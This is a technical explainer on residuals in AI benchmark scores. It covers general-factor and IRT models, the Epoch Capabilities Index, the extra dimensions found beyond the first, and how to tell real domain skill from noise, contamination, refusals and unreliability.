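# Domain-specific residuals in AI benchmark scores: science, languages and vision

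## What is a residual in a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run their AI models on dozens of them, covering subjects such as school mathematics, graduate chemistry, software repair and questions about photographs. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number per model can summarize much of what the whole collection measures. The residual is the part of each score that this number leaves unexplained. It matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model that is strong in general is also strong at virology or at reading Yoruba. A residual may reflect a real strength or weakness in one subject, or it may be noise. Researchers also use the word for several different quantities.

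### Why scores on different benchmarks move together

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a public leaderboard to build a table of scores with a row for each of 591 language models and a column for each of 12 tests. The tests included HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a short scene), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), school questions on US history, and a set of health questions. They correlated every pair of columns, and all 66 correlations were positive. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, whereas ability tests given to people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

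| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | US history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Health | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |

Arithmetic doesn't obviously require knowledge of US history, yet models that score well on one tend to score well on the other, partly because of their size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the adjustable weights that training sets. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, goes further and argues that the dominant dimension in tables of benchmark scores is largely a proxy for scale. Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a table that spans several years will show high correlations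 even where current models diverge. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography* that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the rows are not independent. This makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases them towards the dominant model families.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds produce roughly the same table of scores, so the general factor, the dimension on which every benchmark in a set loads positively, summarizes correlations and need not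 reflect a single mechanism. In the contingent world, a developer who stopped investing in one domain would see its scores there fall behind the rest, and the shortfall would appear in the residuals.

### The one-factor model

To separate the shared part of a score from the rest, start by standardising each column: subtract the column's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1. The one-factor model then reads

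score = loading × general factor + unique part.

Each model has one value of the general factor. This value can't be observed directly, so software estimates it from the scores on all the benchmarks at once. Each benchmark has one loading, which is its correlation with the factor. Kearns writes the model for several factors as x = Lf + e, where L holds the loadings, f the factor scores and e the errors.

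The model assumes that the unique parts of different benchmarks are uncorrelated, so the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Estimation finds the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations.

Because the unique part does not correlate with the general factor either, the shared and unique variances add up to 1. A loading of 0.9 gives a shared variance of 0.9² = 0.81 and a unique variance of 0.19. Variance is in squared units, and the square root of 0.19 is 0.44, so models typically score 0.44 standard deviations above or below what their general capability predicts. In Ilić and Gignac's table, the average test had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which would make the typical gap nearly 9 points. Two models with identical general capability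 could easily score ten points apart on a benchmark that loads at 0.9.

Unique variance has two components. *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model* (Adachi, 2022) writes each observation as the sum of a common part, a specific part and an error, a scheme compatible with Charles Spearman's original conception of factor analysis. The specific part belongs to one benchmark and would reappear if the same models took the test again, but the error would not. Standard factor analysis estimates only the sum of the two. It cannot separate them when each model has a single score on each benchmark, because a weakness in chemistry and an unlucky run can lower a chemistry score in the same way.

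An estimate of a benchmark's reliability, the share of its variance that is not measurement error, lets us divide the unique variance into specific variance and error. If the benchmark with a loading of 0.9 has a reliability of 0.95, error accounts for 5% of its variance. The general factor accounts for 81%, so the specific variance is 95 − 81 = 14%, or nearly three quarters of the unique variance. With a reliability of 0.81, the same loading would leave no specific variance. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97, though short tests can fall well below that.

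A difference can be repeatable without reflecting a skill. Kearns lists several distortions that attach to particular benchmarks, including the phrasing of instructions, the required output format, and contamination, where the test questions appeared in the model's training data. A model that does badly with one answer format will do badly again on a retest, so its low score counts as specific variance even though it isn't evidence of how well the model knows the subject. To attribute the difference to a domain skill, one would want the same models to stand out on another benchmark of the same subject, written by other people in another format.

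Standardising removes any gap between benchmarks that is the same for every model. Suppose every model scores 30 points lower on a Swahili translation of an exam than on the English original. Once each column of scores is standardised to mean 0, the two are identical, so the Swahili column has no unique variance relative to the English one. The gap may matter a great deal to people who speak Swahili, but it doesn't change the ranking of models.

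### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index, one number per model, that combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows its mathematics from item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. IRT works on single questions. In the three-parameter version which Kearns sets out, the probability of a correct answer is

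p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The discrimination a sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. On a question with four options, c is 0.25, so a test-taker whose ability exactly matches the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. A two-parameter version drops the guessing term.

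Epoch AI applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of questions:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, which have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 20 points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%. Moving from an expected 20% to an expected 80% takes 2 ln 4 / α index points, or about 35 for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. Much of the difference in slope comes from how people build the tests.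 *A benchmark is a sensor* (2026) explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark sensitive to a narrow range of capability, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range with more noise.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimates C, D and α together in one fit. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many solutions fit equally well, because adding the same constant to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The paper therefore fixes one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

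Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which returns a range of plausible values for each parameter. Each benchmark now has its own noise level for the scatter of scores around the predicted curve, and the scatter shrinks as the prediction approaches 0% or 100%. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses only scores, not release dates, computing power or developers. Each benchmark's noise level plays roughly the same role as unique variance in the one-factor model and has the same limitation, because it combines a developer's real specialisation with chance fluctuation.

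Suppose a model has C = 2.0 on the 2025 paper's scale, close to the 1.97 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a benchmark has D = 1.6 and α = 2. The predicted score is σ(2 × (2.0 − 1.6)) = σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, or 69%. If the model actually scores 55%, its residual is −14 percentage points.

The model's 55% is the score predicted for a capability index of about 1.70, which is 0.30 below the model's own index and between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on the same scale. Ho and colleagues found the frontier advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the model performs on this benchmark like one from about half a year earlier. The same 14-point shortfall would correspond to a larger capability gap near the top of the curve, where each point takes a larger gain in capability. A drop from a predicted 95% to 81%, for example, corresponds to 0.75 units. Residuals in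 percentage points are therefore hard to compare between easy and hard benchmarks.

A residual can also be compared with the benchmark's noise. If the noise level is 0.10, the value on which Epoch AI centres its prior for a typical benchmark, then the expected scatter at a prediction of 69% is about 9 points. Roughly one score in eight would miss by 14 points or more in either direction, so a single miss of this size is weak evidence of anything. Residuals are also biased towards being small, because the disappointing score helped to determine C. When a model has only a few scores, one bad result lowers C and so hides part of its own residual.

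### Four quantities with one name

The −14 is the simplest kind of residual, the difference between one model's actual and predicted scores on one benchmark. Ho and colleagues looked for patterns in these differences and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out locations from images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things.

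Unique variance is a property of a benchmark rather than of any one model. It measures how widely all the models' scores scatter around their predicted values on that benchmark, and it has no sign. A benchmark can have a large unique variance even if a given model scores exactly as predicted. The 19% in the earlier example is a residual in this sense, and so is the 14% that remains after a retest.

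Estimating a domain factor requires at least two benchmarks. Suppose two chemistry tests load on the general factor at 0.9 and 0.8. If that factor were all they shared, their scores would correlate at 0.72. If the observed correlation is 0.80, models that beat their prediction on one chemistry test also tend to beat it on the other, and a second factor shared only by the chemistry tests would explain the extra 0.08. Statisticians often use a bifactor model for this, in which every test loads on the general factor and on one group factor uncorrelated with it. Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors besides the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading comprehension. Its loadings averaged 0.50, against 0.81 for the general factor.

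Researchers can run the same check on individual questions. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the answers of 29 language models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. After removing the general factor, it found that residual correlations were nearly identical for pairs of questions from the same subject and pairs from different subjects. This result makes strongly separate domain factors unlikely, but the sample was too small to rule out weak ones.

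People also use the word "residual" for a second principal component, which comes from a different technique. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variance, then the best weighted sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. When Epoch AI ran it on the data behind the index, the first component gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second gave positive weights to The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), which test office and computer tasks, and negative weights to the video test VideoMME (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". Its statistical significance was borderline. It combines vision with advanced mathematics, so it is not a purely visual factor. A component like this can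 reflect several domains as well as one company's priorities.

The methods differ mainly in how they treat residuals. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own unique part and keeps it out of the factors. Principal component analysis, as Kearns points out, treats all variance as shared, so variance specific to one benchmark also enters the components. IRT replaces the straight line of the factor model with an S-shaped curve, which suits scores that cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and in its usual form it works on individual answers. The ECI instead fits an IRT curve to average scores. One drawback, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the index, even though the models' answers would be the same.

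The data alone also do not always determine how many dimensions to use. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimated four abilities for each model instead of one. Only 6% of the score table was filled, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the team added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family usually improves on its predecessor. The choice of benchmarks also affects the size of the residuals. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a general factor built mostly from such tests will leave larger residuals on a test of vision or Swahili than one built from a broader mixture.

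### Three tests for an independent progress path

It takes more than a residual to show that chemistry and biology, low-resource languages (those with little digital text available for training) or visual reasoning advance on a path of their own. That claim requires establishing three things, each with different evidence.

One requirement is reliable information. A domain's scores must still contain specific variance after removing the general factor and measurement error, preferably variance that several of the domain's benchmarks share. A practical test is whether a model's results on one chemistry benchmark help predict its results on another, beyond what its index already predicts.

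To test whether a domain can be trained separately, developers or researchers train a model on material from that domain, then measure it on the domain and on everything else. If the domain's scores rise while the index doesn't change, training can improve the domain alone; if everything rises together, the training has improved general capability. A domain might pass this test and still show no specific variance in existing leaderboards because every developer has so far invested in it equally, since residuals reflect only what developers have done, which may be much less than they could do.

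The remaining test is whether the residuals drift over time. A domain whose models always score 14 points below prediction has a large gap but no separate trend. If the gap widens or closes with each generation of models, the domain is improving at a pace the index does not predict. Raw percentages are a poor guide to this, since scores on a benchmark climb quickly when models reach the steep part of its curve and slowly before and after. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method scales every domain to rise at the general index's overall pace. The domain indices can therefore show a one-off jump, or one family of models overtaking its general score, but not whether one domain is improving faster than another in the long run.

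## How much of the difference between models does one number capture?

Estimates of how much of the variance between recent models one number captures range from about half to 90%. Nearly all the analyses find one dominant dimension. Their figures differ mostly because researchers choose different benchmarks, treat missing scores differently and sample wider or narrower ranges of models. They also measure slightly different quantities, so a gap between two percentages may have little to do with the models.

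### The main estimates

Ilić and Gignac used the largest sample, 591 models and 12 tests, and found that a general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. This figure is the average of the tests' squared loadings on the factor. The loadings themselves range from 0.64 to 0.96. In human test batteries, a general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance.

However, a model with only the general factor fitted the scores poorly, although the usual check on the number of dimensions had pointed to one. The fit became acceptable once Ilić and Gignac added the factor for knowledge and reading and allowed three pairs of very similar tests, such as European and US history, to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

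In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a similar analysis on newer models, using the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. One factor explained 75% of the variance overall, but it explained much more for some benchmarks than for others. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest loading, 0.943, which leaves 11% of its variance unexplained. Humanity's Last Exam had the lowest, 0.768, which leaves 41% unexplained.

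*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard, with 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to stand in for paid professional work. Zhu counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had a score on every benchmark. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance.

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI, whose first component captured about half of the variation between models. The benchmarks in its table were much more varied and included video questions, physics puzzles in pictures, computer use and games. GPQA Diamond again had the highest weight, at 0.30, while the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had a weight of 0.19.

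In a separate analysis, Epoch AI correlated the rankings that different benchmarks give the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. If the benchmarks had equal loadings, they would share about 73% of their variance. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Its main text gives a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Its methods note swaps these two numbers and counts 15 benchmarks instead of 17. The order in the main text is probably right, since the text also describes agreement across categories as nearly as high as agreement within them. If so, sharing a category adds about 0.11 to the correlation. None of the four categories isolates chemistry, biology, languages or vision.

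Ho and colleagues measured how closely the capability index reproduces the scores using R², the share of the variance in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the predictions come from a model fitted to the same scores, with about 250 adjustable parameters for 1,324 data points.

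A better check compares the index with a different kind of measurement, the time horizon estimated by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used the index, which combines many benchmarks, to predict the logarithm of the time horizon. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

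| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Variance explained by general factor | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Variance explained by general factor | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | First principal component | 79.4% |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Created since 2023 | First principal component | About half |
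| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair of benchmarks | 17 | Median rank correlation | 0.73 |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | Average R² of the index | 0.71 or 0.81 |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation is arithmetic. The first principal component absorbs part of what is unique to each benchmark, and it absorbs more when there are few benchmarks. If n benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component captures

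(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variance. With r = 0.7, that comes to 76% for five benchmarks and 71% for forty. Five completely unrelated benchmarks would still give a first component of 20%.

The highest estimate comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance in a core battery of five benchmarks. That share implies an average correlation of about 0.875 among the five. In a slightly different set of six benchmarks from the same paper, HumanEval (short programming problems) and MMLU-Pro (hard general-knowledge questions) correlated at only 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 is uncertain, but swapping one or two tests could clearly change the 90% a great deal.

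Percentages can also have different denominators. Zhu's second figure, 74.5%, is the first factor's share of the variance that three factors explain together. It leaves out variance unique to each benchmark, and with a single factor it would be 100% by construction. It doesn't replicate the 75% from Haznitrama and colleagues, which measures something different. Zhu's figure also depends on analysis choices unrelated to the models' abilities. It rose to 94.5% with rank correlations instead of ordinary ones, to 91.8% after a transformation that stretches scores near 0% and 100%, and to 90.2% with one row per base model.

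The choice of benchmarks has a larger effect. Ilić and Gignac concede that their 12 tests included nothing on spatial ability and that this probably inflated their general factor. Three of the tests were composites of general-knowledge questions, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. The average correlation was 0.63 among the six shortest tests and 0.73 among all 12, though short tests are also noisier.

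Neither analysis of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard included a benchmark with images. Haznitrama and colleagues left MMMU-Pro, an exam with pictures and diagrams, out of their factor analysis. Zhu dropped it because it was the only test with images, and requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. The two analyses' figures of 75% and 79.4% therefore describe agreement among text benchmarks and cannot show whether visual ability follows the same dimension.

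Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks for the capability index, up from the 39 used in the component analysis, with index values for 264 models. The list includes visual tests such as GeoBench but none of the well-known multilingual exams, and it covers chemistry and biology mainly through general science tests such as GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field.

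Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so analysts also have to choose how to handle missing scores. Zhu kept only the configurations with complete scores, which reduced the sample from 548 to 96. This avoids guessing the missing scores, but models that have been tested on every benchmark are not a random sample, and Zhu limits the conclusions to them.

Epoch AI's component analysis instead filled in each missing score by averaging the scores of the five most similar models tested on that benchmark, giving closer matches more weight. A filled-in score contains no information about how that particular model departs from the pattern. This method artificially strengthens the general dimension if the models are well matched, but adds noise and weakens it if they are badly matched. The published result doesn't show which effect was larger.

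For its correlation table, Epoch AI compared each pair of benchmarks on the models they had in common, requiring at least five. Each correlation is therefore based on a different group of models, which may cover a very different range of capability.

### The range of models in the sample

The share of variance that one number explains depends on how much the models differ in general capability. Suppose a benchmark score equals general capability plus a residual, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the standard deviation of general capability is 1, the total variance is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, and the residuals contribute 0.09 / 1.09 = 8%. If the models are closer in ability, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the total variance is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, and residuals of the same size contribute 0.09 / 0.25 = 36%.

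| Spread of general capability | Variance due to residuals | Correlation between two such benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.50 |

The capability index also separates distant models easily but is much less informative about the order of the leaders. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, Claude 2.0 stood at 1.40 and GPT-5 at 2.65, while the ten best models were within about 0.2 of each other. On a benchmark with a slope of 2 whose difficulty lies midway between the two models being compared, the gap between Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 corresponds to 55 percentage points. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to 10 points, which is about the typical noise on a benchmark.

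Epoch AI contrasts two benchmarks in its correlation data. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and this wide range raises their correlations with other benchmarks that span many years. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, has scores only for models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

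Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts and repeated the factor analysis, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so 96 configurations are too few to establish its size, or even that it is above zero. With one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

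Kearns had made a similar adjustment for the size of open models, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Both adjustments leave a substantial general dimension in place, so the advantage of newer and bigger models explains a good part of the pattern in benchmark scores but not all of it.

The appropriate figure depends on the comparison. Adjusting for release date also removes real progress, so the unadjusted estimate is better for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model. Choosing between models released in the same month is closer to the narrow-range case, where the residuals matter much more.

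### What lies beyond the first dimension

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions there are mainly because they use different rules for counting them. Each successive dimension has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it captures, in units of one benchmark's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random numbers in a table of the same shape would produce. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a parallel analysis threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below both Kaiser's cutoff of 1 and the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57, so both rules gave one dimension.

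In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in a table of 60 models by 44 tasks, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, which is lenient here because random numbers in a table of that shape would give a largest eigenvalue of about 3.4. The factors were still fairly stable, and all eight re-emerged when the researchers left out 30% of the models. But among 13 models that people had also rated in head-to-head comparisons, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of all the task scores.

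*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, found that three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) together explained 82% of the variance in 27 tasks. It covered only 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, and the fit was poor. It is now mainly of historical interest.

Extra dimensions can also be tested by whether they improve predictions. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors raised this to 80.8%. The gain is small, but the confidence interval on the reduction in error excludes zero, and a similar gain appeared on seven of the eight other benchmarks. However, the gain appeared only with linear prediction methods. Methods built from decision trees,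 which were less accurate overall, did better with the single index. Even if the extra structure is real, one number captures most of what can be predicted from these scores.

Epoch AI's second component, "Claudiness", gives a better idea of what such structure looks like. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
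| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The squared weights in a component add up to 1, so they show how much each benchmark contributes. The four agent benchmarks make up 54% of this component, the two visual ones 20% and FrontierMath 7%. A model scores high on this component if it is better at computer work, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general capability predicts.

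The five Claude models at the top range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Opus 4, so the profile persisted across several releases. The five at the bottom are all from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini). The component separates the two companies' models at least as clearly as it separates two kinds of task. Epoch AI interprets it as a sign of what Anthropic chose to prioritise, but the component alone is not enough to establish what Anthropic prioritised in training.

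### Four axes instead of one

The four-axis version of the capability index, built in 2026, needs more than one dimension because it covers both people and AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can produce both orderings.

In the new version, each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four positive loadings that measure how much it draws on each ability. The model multiplies abilities by loadings, adds the results, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and puts the total through an S-shaped curve that starts at the score a random guesser would get. Because the abilities are added, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The builders also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not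 converge. A compromise between the two versions predicted less well.

They named the axes after the benchmarks that draw on one ability and almost nothing else:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology (questions on hazardous knowledge), the science subsets of GPQA, FrontierMath |
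| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other tests with long tasks |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older question-answering tests |

The builders compared versions of the model by hiding each score in turn, calculating the probability the model gave it, and adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. A higher total means better predictions. The version with four axes scored about 1,000 units higher than the version with one (standard error 33) and 191 units higher than the version with three.

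A gain of that size is strong evidence against putting people and AI models on a single scale, but weaker evidence about differences among the models themselves. The comparison included nine groups of human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, and the puzzles on which people and models differ most. Some of the 1,000 units must come from no longer forcing people and models into the same order. The builders did not report the gain for AI models alone, which is the number needed to judge how much the ordinary index misses.

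The axes also depend on assumptions, because only 6% of the table contains a score. The model has to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker. With no extra assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes that explained the data about equally well. Runs still produced different axes after the builders required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The runs converged only after the builders added the assumption about model families, with larger expected gains over longer gaps between releases.

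The two assumptions together added about 107 units of predictive accuracy, far less than the extra axes did. They mainly selected one of several plausible descriptions of the same scores. The final version's ten runs still split six to four on where to place the human groups and 18 older or small AI models, differing mostly on the agentic axis. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well and agree on the frontier models.

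The Legacy QA axis probably partly reflects the age of its tests. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no scores for models released after mid-2024, so any current model's position on that axis is based on assumptions rather than measurement. None of the other three axes matches a single domain. Chemistry and biology share an axis with advanced mathematics, the picture-based physics puzzles share one with abstract reasoning, and no axis represents languages.

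## How can a real domain skill be told apart from noise?

A model's score in one subject can be far from its predicted score for reasons unrelated to how well it knows the subject. The cause may be chance, or it may be something that recurs on every run and so counts as specific variance, such as a safety filter that blocks biology questions. This problem comes up often because most benchmarks report separate scores for parts of the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 363 entries that report such scores and 91 that do not.

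### Where false residuals come from

Scores on a handful of questions depend heavily on luck. If a model would answer 60% of all possible chemistry questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points on a 22-question test, against 2.4 points on a 400-question test. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) shows how badly short tests can mislead. The researchers split an exam for trainee primary school teachers into three similar forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On one form, 384 candidates did well in mathematics and badly in science. On each of the other two forms, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Among 373 candidates with the opposite profile, about half scored higher in science on the next form.

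A benchmark's chemistry portion can be short, so its reliability may be a concern even if the whole benchmark's is not. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) argues that reliability is rarely a concern for AI benchmarks because they contain so many questions, but also points out that developers can clone a question many times, and clones add less information than new questions. Suppose a 400-question test consists of 40 problems in ten versions each, and a model's errors on versions of the same problem correlate at 0.5. The test is then as precise as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 73 independent questions. Reliability estimates based on correlations between questions will not reveal this, because answers to clones are highly correlated.

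Training on test data produces a residual that remains however many times the model is retested. If 30 questions of a 200-question chemistry test appeared in a model's training data, and the model would otherwise answer 60% correctly, memorising those 30 answers raises its score to 66%. Rewriting the questions is one way to detect this. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

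Refusals matter most in biology, where developers make models decline questions that could help someone build a weapon, and filters can also block harmless questions. A model that correctly answers 70% of the biology questions it attempts but refuses one in ten will score 63% if the grader counts refusals as errors. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* found that missing answers from several models clustered in particular domains, and warned that scoring them as wrong could create false domain structure. A filter can also lower a model's scores on every biology benchmark at once, which would look like a domain factor. Reporting refusals separately helps, but accuracy on the remaining questions may overstate the model's skill if it refused the hardest ones.

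Prompts and tools differ between evaluations too. A model with a code interpreter can calculate a reaction yield that another model has to work out in text, and a tight limit on answer length lowers scores most on questions that need long calculations. Either could look like a difference in chemistry knowledge.

The last source is the sample of models. Suppose 50 people fine-tune the same base model, which saw little chemistry in training, and submit the results to a leaderboard. The leaderboard has 50 models with a chemistry shortfall but only one independent observation of it. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by using clustering and their judgement to cut 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591.

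### Correcting for unreliability

Measurement error weakens correlations, so two noisy tests of the same ability can look like tests of different abilities. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* traces the model of this effect to Charles Spearman in 1904. The correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose a chemistry score with a reliability of 0.60 correlates at 0.725 with a total score whose reliability is 0.97. The total appears to explain only 53% of the variance in chemistry (0.725²). Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.725 / √(0.60 × 0.97) = 0.95, so the total would explain 90% of the variance if both scores were free of error. Noise therefore accounts for most of the 47% that the total appeared to leave unexplained.

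*A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives examples from an exam for doctors in training. One of the exam's six subscores correlated at 0.80 with the rest of the exam, or about 0.97 after correction for measurement error. Another correlated at 0.37, or only 0.41 after correction, so it measured something quite different.

The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If they are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. If cloned questions make them too high, the corrected correlation is too low and the domain looks more distinct than it is.

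### Haberman's test for a subscore

Even if a domain is distinct, a benchmark can have too few questions in it to show this. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed a way to decide whether a subscore, the score on one part of a test, is worth reporting. The method compares two estimates of the true subscore, meaning the subscore without measurement error. One is based on the observed subscore and the other on the observed total score. The subscore adds value only if its estimate is more accurate.

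Accuracy here means the proportion by which an estimate reduces the mean squared error, compared with guessing the average for everyone. For the subscore, Sinharay and colleagues prove that this proportion equals its reliability. For the total, it equals the squared correlation between the true subscore and the observed total, which separates into two parts: the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total, and the total's reliability. A subscore therefore adds value if

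subscore reliability > (correlation of true subscore with true total)² × total reliability.

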